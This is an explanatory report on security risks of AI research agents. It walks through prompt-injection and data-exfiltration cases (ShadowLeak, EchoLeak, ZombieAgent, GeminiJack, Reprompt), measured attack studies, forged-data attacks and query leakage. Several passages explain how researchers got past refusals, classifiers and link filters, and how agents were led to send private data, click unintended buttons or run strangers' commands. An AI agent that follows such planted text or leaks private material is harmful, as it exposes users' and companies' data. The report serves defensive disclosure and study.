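# Security Risks of Research Agents in Companies and in Personal Use

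## What a research agent does and how its risks differ from a chat model's

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches for material, reads many sources and writes a report with citations. Companies usually sell these agents under the name "deep research". Google introduced one in 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity followed in 2025. Typical uses include market analysis, literature reviews and due diligence (the checks a firm makes before committing to a partner or a purchase), according to Google's developer page *Gemini Deep Research agent*. Many of these agents can search the user's own material as well as the web. They do this through connectors, which are links that let an agent read, and sometimes write to, an account such as a mailbox or a file store. Google's agent can draw on a user's mail, files and chats, according to The Decoder's *Google's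 Gemini Deep Research feature now taps into Gmail, Drive and Chat*. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists Google Drive and SharePoint among the stores its agent can search.

A chat model answers from its training and the text in the conversation, without searching or using tools. Its main risks are that someone types in information that should have stayed private, or that the model produces something false or harmful. A research agent has these risks too, but it also reads material that strangers have written and sends requests that strangers can see, often for many minutes with nobody watching.

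### The research loop

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 34 security studies and splits the agent's work into four stages. In planning, the agent breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. In retrieval, it sends the queries to a search engine, looks through the results and opens some of the pages, PDFs and forum threads. It then weighs the evidence by dropping duplicates, settling conflicts and picking the claims that will go into the answer. Finally, it writes a long report with sections and citations. The paper separates retrieval from weighing because fetching a bad page and accepting its claims are different failures, and an agent may fetch a false page but then reject it.

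Most current systems rely on the language model to assess sources by how authoritative, consistent and recent they look. Agreement between sources is weak evidence of accuracy on the open web, because several sites may have copied the same error or may belong to the same person.

The stages repeat. After each round of reading, the agent decides whether to follow something up, try a different approach, read more of one source or stop, so what it reads determines what it searches for next. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the product's safety document, describes the agent as "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters". Much of the agent's usefulness depends on this, because a fixed list of searches would miss whatever the user did not know to ask about. But it also gives the writer of an early page some influence over every later search.

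Luo and colleagues asked an agent which portable power station to buy, having planted a buying guide that mentioned an invented measure of quality. The guide contained no instructions and did not name the product they wanted to promote. In the next round, the agent searched for the invented measure by name and found a planted laboratory report about it. It ended up ranking the promoted product first, although that product led on none of the four ordinary criteria. The test used a small artificial web and a simple agent that searched in three rounds, so it demonstrates how an agent can be misled through its search loop, but not how often this happens with commercial products.

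Commercial runs are longer. Google estimates that a single user request triggers about 80 searches for a typical task and up to 160 for a large one. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is an hour.

### One question in two systems

Suppose that a purchasing manager at a machine builder wants to know whether a small foreign maker of valves would be a sound supplier.

A chat model answers within seconds, drawing on the manager's question and whatever its training material contained about the firm. Strangers wrote that material, almost certainly without this question in mind. The question goes only to the company that runs the model. Only the manager reads the answer, which may be out of date or invented. If the manager pastes in the valve maker's quotation, an outsider's text enters the conversation, but the manager chose that text and can see it on the screen.

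A research agent with access to mail, files and the web starts in much the same way as a chat model. It reads the request, may ask a clarifying question, and proposes a plan, which ChatGPT users can edit before the research begins. Up to this point, all the input has come from the manager and gone only to the provider.

The agent then searches the mailbox for the valve maker's name. It finds quotations, delivery promises, a colleague's complaint about a late sample and a few newsletters. The valve maker wrote much of this, and anyone who knows the manager's email address could have added to it. The agent's working text now contains prices and names, although nothing has yet gone further than the provider's servers.

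In the file store, the agent opens a draft contract, a spreadsheet with the highest price the firm would pay, and a specification that names an unannounced machine. Colleagues wrote most of these files, but some are PDFs from outside the firm. Google warns developers that a malicious file could contain hidden text meant to manipulate the agent's output.

Information starts to leave the organisation when the agent searches the web. The agent looks up the valve maker together with words such as "insolvency" or "recall", and possibly a part number or the name of the unannounced machine. The search company receives each query, and every site the agent opens receives a request. The agent reads the valve maker's website, a rival's comparison page, a trade forum thread and a local newspaper. Several of the writers of these pages have a stake in the outcome, and the manager would have trouble finding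 out who wrote the forum posts.

The report is ten pages long, with dozens of citations. The manager reads the summary and forwards it to the purchasing committee, whose members have seen neither the manager's original question nor the sources. Someone saves the report in the shared file store. A colleague's agent may find it there next year and treat it as an internal document, so that a claim from the trade forum appears to be the firm's own knowledge.

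### Trust boundaries and attackers

In security research, a trust boundary is a point where content or requests pass between parties with different authority or reliability. Luo and colleagues identify five in a research agent. The first lies between the user and the agent, because the user may have bad intentions, as when an employee presents a harmful request as research. The second and widest lies between the agent and the open web, where the agent controls neither the wording of a page nor its rank in the results. Most of the research deals with this boundary. Intermediaries form the third. An advertiser or a tampered search service can insert or replace results, and the search company and the network operator can see what the agent requests. The fourth is inside the agent, between weighing and planning, where something from a web page turns into the next search. If the agent splits its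 work among sub-agents, this boundary also includes the messages and memory they share. The fifth lies between the report and whoever uses it, whether a purchasing committee or another agent.

None of the five runs between the manager's mailbox and the web. This matters because the agent does not keep its sources apart. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, points out that all connected tools sit inside a single trust boundary, so data from one source can turn up in a query to another even without an attacker. The post cites OpenAI's documentation, which told users that ChatGPT may use information from connectors when it searches the web.

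Luo and colleagues also grade the people who might want to interfere. The table applies their scale to the valve maker's case and shows how many of the 34 studies consider each level. Some studies consider two levels.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Who it could be in the supplier review | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, since there is no attacker | Nobody: the agent invents a reference by itself | 1 |
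| C1 | Publish web pages | The valve maker, or a rival | 23 |
| C2 | Edit other people's pages that agents already find often | Someone who comments in the trade forum | 3 |
| C3 | Put entries into the list of search results | A buyer of advertising slots | 2 |
| C4 | Give the agent requests as its user | An employee with bad intentions | 5 |
| C5 | Watch queries or traffic without changing them | The search company or a network operator | 2 |
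| C6 | Control a service that the agent depends on | Whoever runs, or has broken into, a search service or tool server | 0 |

An attacker at level C1 is the weakest, with no knowledge of what the agent will search for and no control over where a page will rank, but anyone with a website can be one. Luo and colleagues order the levels from weakest to strongest, but the order is only a rough guide. A network operator who can only watch is hardly more dangerous to a report's conclusions than someone who can rewrite a popular forum post, and they conclude that the type of access matters more than its strength.

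The scale also reflects research on the open web, so it has no level for an attacker who can only e-mail the manager, though this may be the easiest way into an agent with a mail connector. The empty bottom row is another weakness because agents increasingly get web pages through search and crawling services run by other companies. No study in the survey tested what happens when one of those services is hostile.

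### Instructions in the material

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the attack when researchers mostly assumed that attackers had to type into the model directly. The paper showed that an attacker could instead put instructions where a system was likely to retrieve them, and demonstrated this against Bing's chat service and code-completion tools. The consequences included data theft and control over which other services the system called.

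Prompt injection works because language models follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes them useful, but cannot reliably tell from an instruction's origin whether they should follow it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request, the developer's rules, an e-mail and a web page all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes language. Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes an outsider's text as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce something it should refuse. The distinction matters to firms because a developer who thinks injection is a kind of jailbreak may conclude that it can only embarrass the company that made the model, when the person who loses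 data is usually an innocent user.

An injected instruction can affect an agent that its writer did not target. Embrace The Red had put an instruction in a work ticket to test Devin, an agent that writes software, and the ticket was still there during the later test of ChatGPT's agent. ChatGPT's agent read the ticket during an unrelated task and started looking for a messaging tool to post with.

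OpenAI's *Deep research system card* describes two harms that can result. The attacker can make the agent give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or reveal information that the user wanted to keep private. In the supplier review, hidden text on the valve maker's website could lead the agent to give a favourable verdict or to reveal the spreadsheet with the price ceiling. False evidence can also produce a favourable verdict without any hidden instructions.

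### Private data, outside content and a way out

Willison argues that data theft becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Security writers call the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it exfiltration. An agent without private data has little worth stealing. If it reads nothing from outside, an outsider has no way to give it instructions, and if it cannot send anything out, it cannot leak the data.

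The supplier review needs all three. The mailbox holds both private data and outside content, because anyone can write to it. Web searches bring in more outside content and also give data a way out, since a search query is itself a message to another company. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes a similar case in which an agent reads customer records and searches the web for background on each customer. One page it finds belongs to an attacker and contains invisible text, and the agent then copies a customer's record into its next search. That example is hypothetical, but *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, reports a comparable leak from a real mailbox in the company's own test of ChatGPT's agent.

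"Read-only" access is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because an agent that can't change anything in a mailbox can still disclose its contents. OpenAI requires developers to turn off human approval when deep research models call connected tools, reasoning that searching and fetching only read data and that review would add little. Yet in OpenAI's own example, the customer record leaks through a search.

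Willison argues from experience. He lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That pattern supports his account of the mechanism, but he gives no measured rates of how often attackers succeed. The rule also covers only theft. A planted page can distort a report even when no private data is present, and an agent can disclose a secret in a search without any attacker.

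### What carries over from chat

Research agents share several risks with chat models. An agent can invent a fact or a reference, and a user can get it to produce harmful text. Whatever the user types or uploads goes to the provider, and OpenAI applies the same retention and privacy settings to deep research as to ordinary chats. Developers may have somewhat less choice about storage, because Google's agent must run in the background and background runs require it.

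The new failures concern what the system does over a series of steps. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested eight agent designs with 14 types of attack. They counted a break when the log showed the agent overstepping its authority, such as by using a forbidden tool or treating a stranger's text as an order. The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for the most resistant design to 0.51 for the least. When they switched off lasting memory in some agents, breaks from planted passages and manipulated plans fell by up to 35 percent. All the designs used the same language model, which suggests that the differences came from the memory, tools and permissions around it.

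The study relied mainly on one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B, and did not run a plain chat model for comparison. Two of its figures are also hard to reconcile. The summary gives a figure below 0.20 for attacks through prompts, but a table shows all eight designs breaking under direct prompt injection in at least 30 percent of runs. These limits make the study better evidence that design matters than evidence for any particular rate.

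Many people already use something between a chat model and a research agent. According to OpenAI's help page on connected apps, an ordinary ChatGPT conversation can search connected services and take actions such as creating or updating information, sometimes after asking for approval. Deep research in ChatGPT only reads from these services, so the chat product has more authority in this respect. Most of Willison's cases also concern chat products and assistants. The main difference is that a research agent runs more searches, reads more text from strangers and works longer without supervision.

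It is harder to establish whether the user would notice a problem. ChatGPT shows the plan, the sources and a history of the agent's activity, which is more than a chat model offers. But Luo and colleagues argue that a reader is unlikely to check any one citation among dozens, and that a false claim seems more credible when the claims around it are correct. This is plausible, though they also say that how people read and trust long reports still needs research. A leak is even harder to notice, because the finished report may be accurate and the only trace may be in the activity history. The last row of the table is therefore based on judgement rather than measurement.

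| | Chat model | Chat product with search and connectors | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training, the prompt and pasted text | Also some web results and items from connected accounts | Also many web pages, e-mails and files that the user may never have opened |
| Authority | Writes an answer | Reads accounts; in some products also creates or changes items | Reads accounts throughout a run, often without approval for each step |
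| Number of steps | One answer per message | A few searches | Dozens of searches or more, each depending on earlier reading |
| Outward traffic | The conversation, to the provider | Also some queries and page requests | Also a long series of queries and requests, which private material may shape |
| Type of failure | False, outdated or harmful text | Also leaked data or an unwanted action | Also a distorted conclusion or a leak that builds up over many steps |
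| Chance that the user notices | Moderate for errors in a short answer | Moderate for errors, lower for leaks | Low for a single false claim in a long report, and lower for leaks |

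## How hidden instructions make an agent send out private data

In June 2025, researchers at Radware reported that a single e-mail from a stranger could make ChatGPT's research agent send private information from a Gmail account to the stranger's server. They called the flaw ShadowLeak. The agent read a mailbox, followed up something it found there and opened a web page, all of which it also does in normal research.

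### ShadowLeak step by step

The attack began with an e-mail that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the agent. The sender of such an e-mail can hide the instructions from a human reader, for instance with white letters on a white background, because the agent reads the underlying text, not the image on the screen. The researchers instructed the agent to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the mailbox and look them up on what appeared to be a company compliance service. The service was actually a server that the researchers controlled.

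The mailbox also held a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and address. Neither e-mail did anything by itself, but the attack could begin when the user asked for something that led the agent to both.

In Radware's example, the user asked the agent to research the day's e-mails about the process for a new employee. The user did not mention the outside e-mail and did not need to open it. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not click a link or attachment. The user still has to start a task that leads the agent to the planted text, so the name is a little misleading, but almost any request about recent mail would be enough.

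The agent then read the two messages and treated the stranger's instructions as part of its task. It put the employee's details into a web address on the researchers' server and opened it with its browsing tool.

The theft was complete as soon as the agent sent the request, whatever page came back, because a web server can record every address that a visitor requests, including any data in the address. The agent did not ask the user for confirmation, and nothing on the user's screen showed that it had sent a request.

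The researchers' e-mail worked only after earlier attempts had failed. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and it refused again when the e-mail claimed that the user had asked for this. At one point it treated the address as suspicious and looked it up in a search engine instead of opening it. The researchers concluded that they could persuade the model fairly easily that the task was legitimate. The software that carries out the model's requests was harder to get past because it had its own checks. The researchers evaded these with a pretext that led the model to disguise the personal data before passing it to the software, so the checks did not detect it. The agent also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see why an attempt had failed.

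ChatGPT had safeguards that would probably have stopped a careless attacker, but they did not stop one who could see the result of each attempt and try again.

Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded in 100 percent of repeated tests, but it doesn't say how many tests it ran. Radware also sells protection for AI agents and advertises it on the same page. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw, but the tests covered only one carefully prepared attack on a test mailbox, so the result can't be used to estimate how likely an attack on a company's staff would be to succeed.

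Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that passes on such reports. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers. On 3 September, it acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved. The flaw was public by 22 September, when Thailand's computer emergency team published *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (ThaiCERT, 2025).

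Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but argues that the same pattern would work with any connector that brings in text from outsiders, such as shared files, calendar invitations or records in a customer database. This follows from how the attack works, and later cases involving other products support it.

### Why company monitoring misses the leak

A company that worries about data theft usually watches its own equipment. It may filter traffic between staff and the internet through a web gateway, run monitoring software on each laptop, and restrict what the browser can do. These controls all sit on or near the employee's device.

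The agent's browsing tool runs on OpenAI's servers, so in ShadowLeak the employee's details went from Gmail to OpenAI and then to the attacker, without passing through the company's gateway. Traffic there would have shown only an employee sending a question to ChatGPT and receiving a report. Radware calls this a service-side leak. The provider is best placed to notice it, and a company that wants to control where the agent sends requests has to rely on whatever limits the provider offers.

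EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers send out private data through the victim's own browser. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, answers questions by retrieving relevant e-mails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks, found the flaw, and Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

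As in ShadowLeak, the attacker sent an e-mail containing instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the e-mail together with internal material. The researchers who found the flaw covered many common office subjects in one long e-mail, which made an ordinary question more likely to retrieve it. Copilot then picked out sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers fetch images automatically when they display a page, so the employee's browser sent the data out as soon as the answer appeared.

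Several protections had to fail for this to work. Microsoft ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, but the finders addressed their e-mail to a human reader and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier let it through. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. Copilot also normally shows which e-mails it has used, but the finders got it to leave theirs out. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes a chain of bypasses that started from one e-mail.

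Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent.

Radware considers service-side leaks more dangerous than leaks through the browser, partly because browser traffic crosses the company's network, where someone could notice it. It also found that OpenAI limited which sites an image could come from but saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open itself. Both points are fair, but the chance of noticing a browser leak may be small in practice. In EchoLeak, the browser's request went to a Microsoft address, which a company that runs its office on Microsoft software is unlikely to block or examine closely.

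### Later cases

ShadowLeak put stolen data in the web addresses that ChatGPT opened. OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by forbidding ChatGPT to alter addresses, so it could open them only as it found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researchers got around this rule by supplying a set of complete addresses in advance, each with an assigned meaning. The agent then conveyed the data through its choice of which addresses to open.

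The data still got out even though the agent followed the new rule exactly. This kind of leak needs many small requests to the same server, which should make it easier for the provider to notice than ShadowLeak's single request. But it also shows the weakness of blocking one route at a time, the kind of fix Willison had noticed in his list of earlier cases.

Radware again claims a 100 percent success rate. This time Bugcrowd reproduced the attack before passing the report to OpenAI, so Radware is not the only one to confirm that the flaw existed. ZombieAgent also worked in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with a connected mailbox, without a deep research task. Radware demonstrated variants that stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory or spread to the victim's contacts.

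Google's corporate assistant had a similar flaw, which Noma Security found in June 2025 and named GeminiJack. It affected Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search systems, and Google has since patched it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that an attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or e-mail, and an employee's routine search would then trigger them. The researchers said the attack could have exposed e-mails, calendars and documents. Three large providers had the same kind of flaw within about a year, which suggests a weakness in the products' shared design more than carelessness at any one company.

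Another attack, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the security company Varonis could start the attack with one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link opened Copilot with an instruction already entered. Copilot then connected to the attacker's server, which could keep sending requests for information, such as details of the user's files, home or travel plans, even after the user had closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against leaks applied only to the initial request. Because the later instructions came from the server, nobody could tell from the link what information the attacker wanted.

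Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak did affect that product, however, so it isn't necessarily safer in general. The personal and business versions of Copilot differ in what they can access and in how an outsider's text gets in, so a security finding about one is weak evidence about the other. An employee who uses a personal Copilot account for work may also lack protections that the employer has paid for.

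### Leaks under controlled conditions

These cases show that a leak is possible, but they come from researchers who kept working until they succeeded. Two studies with a fixed design give a better idea of how often such attacks work. Both report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker reaches a stated goal, but they set different goals.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They put a fake secret key into the agent's working text and asked the agent to summarise a web page. Instructions on the page told the agent to send the key to a server that logged every request. They placed these instructions in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page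 directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the key whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent. It did so in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the whole key at once, but in only 185 of 240 when told to send it in pieces, apparently because longer instructions give a small model more chances to make a mistake. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, which rules out chance as the explanation.

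In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the summary the user received looked normal. Companies often test an AI system by reading what it writes, but that test would have missed nearly every leak in this experiment.

In 30 runs, telling the model to treat web text as information and never as commands lowered the rate from 100 to 67 percent. Labeling the text as untrusted made no difference. Both results fit Willison's account of why injection works, although a larger model might have responded better to the warnings.

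The 88 percent figure is not an estimate for commercial products. The agent could see the key without searching for it and had almost no safety instructions. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker, but argue that larger models might be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully and use tools more reliably.

An earlier study gives reason to doubt that this is generally true. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) compared 28 models in an agent that could read web pages and search a fictional company's internal documents. One document contained a secret about a project's budget. The user asked for a summary of a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent looked up the secret and sent it to the researchers' server. As in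 ShadowLeak, the agent had to take several steps in the right order.

Each of the 28 models faced 1,068 attacks, made from 89 sets of instructions in 12 versions each. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4 percent of attacks, and Mercury, the next most vulnerable model, in 29.1 percent. Fifteen models leaked it in fewer than 2 percent, and six never did, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano.

Model size did not explain the differences. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 leaked the secret more often than the 32-billion one (28.3 against 8.2 percent), but larger versions of Hermes 4 leaked it less often, and the largest did so only once. Rall and colleagues credit the developers' safety training, particularly OpenAI's practice of teaching models to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text that arrives through a tool. This is plausible, but the study compared finished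 models and did not isolate the effect of training. Some of the smallest models may also have scored well because they could not complete the steps needed to leak the secret.

The test may overstate the risk because the researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the page into the search results. It may also understate the risk, since they tried every attack only once and a real attacker can try repeatedly. Several of the most successful attacks had been public since at least 2023, so some developers had evidently not trained their models against well-known examples.

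For a company, how much risk varies between models matters more than any average. One agent could be a hundred times riskier than another with the same connectors and permissions because it runs a different model, and the buyer of a finished product can't always tell which model it uses or when the provider will change it.

### Better resistance to commands

More recent results suggest that strong models have become much harder to hijack with known attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 935 existing injection attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The agent worked in a simulated office with e-mail, chat, file storage, banking and travel booking. The attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases, although the agent had no defence beyond the model's training. Luo and colleagues also found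 ordinary prompt injection nearly ineffective when they tested ways of manipulating research reports, though their attacker wanted to change a product recommendation rather than steal data.

This is real progress compared with many of the 2025 models, but it was measured on a fixed collection of attacks that model developers can study and train against. ShadowLeak's early versions also failed, and Radware succeeded by changing them. The 0.2 percent rate is therefore a much better guide to the risk from an attacker who copies a known example than from one who works on a single product for weeks.

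### Forged facts instead of commands

Choi and colleagues wanted to compare commands with what they call agent data injection, not to show that agents had become safer. An attacker using this method forges a fact that the agent relies on, such as who sent an e-mail, instead of giving the agent orders.

When an agent opens a mailbox, the mail tool gives the model structured text. The mail system supplies some parts, such as the sender's address and the date. These are called trusted data because an outsider cannot normally choose them freely. The subject and body are untrusted because they come from whoever wrote the e-mail. Punctuation and labels mark where each part begins and ends.

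An ordinary program reads such punctuation by strict rules, but a language model interprets it and sometimes gets it wrong. If the body of an e-mail contains text that resembles the start of another e-mail, the model may treat that text as a second message from whatever sender the attacker has named. The models in this study often accepted inexact imitations that a normal program would have treated as plain text, whereas older attacks on databases work only if the attacker reproduces the correct symbols.

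The paper expresses the difference from a hidden command in a formula. *I* stands for the instructions from the user and developer, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. The agent should compute a response from *I*, *T* and *U* + *A*.

- With a hidden command, the model responds almost as if it had received *I* + *A*, *T* and *U*. The attacker's text has become an instruction.
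- With a forged fact, it responds almost as if it had received *I*, *T* + *A* and *U*. The attacker's text has become something the system vouches for.

In the supplier review described earlier, the purchasing manager might tell the agent to open only links sent by colleagues. The valve maker could then write an e-mail that appears to the model to contain a second message, from the manager's colleague, with a link to a test report. The agent would open the link because it appeared to meet the manager's condition. This hypothetical attack would not by itself send the price ceiling to the valve maker, but it shows how a sensible precaution can fail if it depends on information that an outsider can forge.

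Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own, without an agent. They asked simple questions about structured data, such as who had written the first comment, and counted how often the models gave the forged answer. The models did so in 31 to 43 percent of attacks on office-type data and 33 to 100 percent of attacks on web pages. In the simulated office, forged data succeeded in 49.1 percent of 108 attacks on the same GPT-5.2 agent, compared with 0.2 percent of cases for commands.

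Defences designed to catch commands did little to stop the attacks. A filter that scans incoming text flagged 326 of the 935 command attacks and none of the 108 forgeries, because the forgeries contained nothing that looked like a command. Another defence, which checks whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request, let 94 of the 108 forgeries through because the agent was still doing the user's task, only with false information. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason in just one case. A system that strictly tracked where each piece of data came from stopped all the attacks, but made the agent much less useful.

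The attack also worked in tests on real products. In three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a planted product review could make the agent press "Buy Now" when it was trying to press "Read More". Three programming agents mistook a stranger's advice for that of a project's maintainer and tried to run the stranger's command. The click attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser because Atlas labels the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

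Most of the affected products asked the user for approval before acting, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome showed a request to click without identifying the target. The programming agents gave reasons that sounded convincing because they were based on the forged facts, so a user who trusted the explanation would approve the attack.

These demonstrations concern unwanted clicks and commands, and none of them made a research agent leak a mailbox. The 49.1 percent figure covers several kinds of manipulation in a simulated office. The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data, but according to The Hacker News, the researchers extracted this information from GPT, Claude and Gemini models with varying effort and expect that to remain possible. The danger for research agents is still easy to see, because much of their work is deciding which sources to believe.

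### Demonstrated flaws and confirmed thefts

All of these attacks came from researchers. It is much less clear whether criminals have used them. The table gives dates for the cases with a known timetable. The EchoLeak dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the publication date for ZombieAgent comes from a Radware press release (2026).

| Flaw | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Made public | Evidence of real theft |
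|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Microsoft says there was none |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | By 22 September 2025 | Radware describes only tests |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Radware describes only tests; one disputed claim |
| Agent data injection | Before July 2026 | The finders knew of no fix in July 2026 | July 2026 | No public report of use |

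*ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, makes the disputed claim that thefts occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw. The entry is labeled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. Radware, which found the flaw, mentions no victims outside its own tests. The AI-generated text most likely misreports a demonstration as a real incident.

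SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's disclosure that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in a real attack. Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but its denial carries more weight because the company runs the service and can examine records that outsiders cannot see.

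A lack of reported attacks is little reassurance, because victims may not notice this kind of theft. Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, but a successful ShadowLeak attack would have left the victim with a useful report, an unremarkable e-mail in the inbox and no trace on the company's network. Each of the three repaired flaws also stayed open for between roughly seven weeks and four months after the vendor learned of it, and for an unknown time before that.

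## What an agent's searches reveal about private work

A research agent can leak private information without any instructions from an attacker. After reading an internal document, it may search the web for related information and include part of the document in its query. This is called query leakage, a term that also covers what the agent's choice of websites reveals.

In the supplier review, the name of the unannounced machine could leak this way. A filter that looks for hidden commands would let such a search through because the search contains none.

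### Who receives the searches

People outside the search company may also see a query. In 2025, website owners found what looked like whole ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a tool that shows them which searches brought up their sites. According to TechSpot, web analytics consultant Jason Packer and a colleague spent weeks reproducing the fault and found that the leaked queries began with the address of an OpenAI page. Google had split this address into ordinary search words, and owners of sites that ranked highly for those words saw the prompts in their reports.

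Packer thinks ChatGPT sent the user's entire prompt to the search engine when it should have sent a few words. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed an error that "temporarily" affected a small number of queries. But Packer suspected that every prompt that needed a Google search had been at risk. Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?* reports that OpenAI declined to give a more precise number.

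This fault exposed what users had typed into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not what an agent had read in their files. But it shows that a search can be seen by people the user never thought of, including the owners of sites that only appear in the results.

Providers can limit what an agent's searches reveal. Microsoft says that Copilot usually sends only part of the prompt to its search engine, Bing, after removing identifiers of the user and the organisation. It also promises not to share the queries with advertisers or anyone else outside Microsoft. However, Microsoft explains in its privacy documentation that Bing's data-handling practices differ from those that apply to prompts and answers.

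Removing account identifiers also doesn't remove names from the query itself. According to Microsoft's 2024 help page *Privacy and protections*, a search could include a few terms from an uploaded file if Copilot needed them to understand the prompt. If one of those terms is a company's name or a product's code name, Bing still receives it.

### The mosaic effect

Several individually harmless queries can together reveal a secret, which is known as the mosaic effect, so checking each query for secrets would not catch every leak. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Lee's Market, a fictional food retailer whose internal documents show that its online traffic grew by 15 percent in 2020.

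The agent has to find Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020 and then use that figure to answer a question about public information, such as the year in which some other quantity was 15 percent. Its first two web searches are about the traffic growth. Its third is about the public question and contains the figure 15 percent.

The first two searches show what the agent was looking for, and only the third contains the answer, without identifying what it refers to. Anyone who reads all three in order can guess that the agent found the growth figure between the second and third searches, and that Lee's Market grew by 15 percent.

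The first two searches, which caused part of the leak, were also unnecessary because the answer was in the company's own files.

### How MosaicLeaks measures leaks

Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 chains of questions in which each answer helps with a later question. Each chain has two to seven questions, with an average of 3.4. The agent needs both internal documents and the web for 790 chains, only internal documents for 207, and only the web for four. The internal documents belong to three invented companies, and the web pages come from a fixed collection.

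A language model drafted the questions, and two of the researchers checked those that passed automatic filtering. To select questions likely to cause leaks, the researchers had a model write a few web searches for each question that linked two documents, and they dropped the question if none of the searches contained the connecting fact. An agent can solve the chains without leaking anything, but the leakage rates describe tasks that encourage leaks rather than typical office work.

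A second language model plays the observer. It sees every web query from one task in the order the agent sent them, but not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. A search company could have this view, as could a logging service or a browser extension. Gurung and colleagues measure three levels of leakage:

- Intent leakage means that the observer can work out which questions the agent is researching.
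- Answer leakage means that the observer can correctly answer a specific question about the company's documents.
- Full-information leakage means that the observer can state a true private fact without a question to guide it.

Answer leakage somewhat overstates the danger, because the observer has the question and so knows what to look for. Full-information leakage is the most serious kind, because the observer finds the secret without the question.

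The study's main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of runs in which the observer gets at least one private answer or claim fully or partly right. It doesn't cover the intent behind the searches, which can also be sensitive. A series of searches about one firm's debts, patents and shareholders could reveal a planned takeover even if none of them contained internal figures.

### Training for success increased leakage

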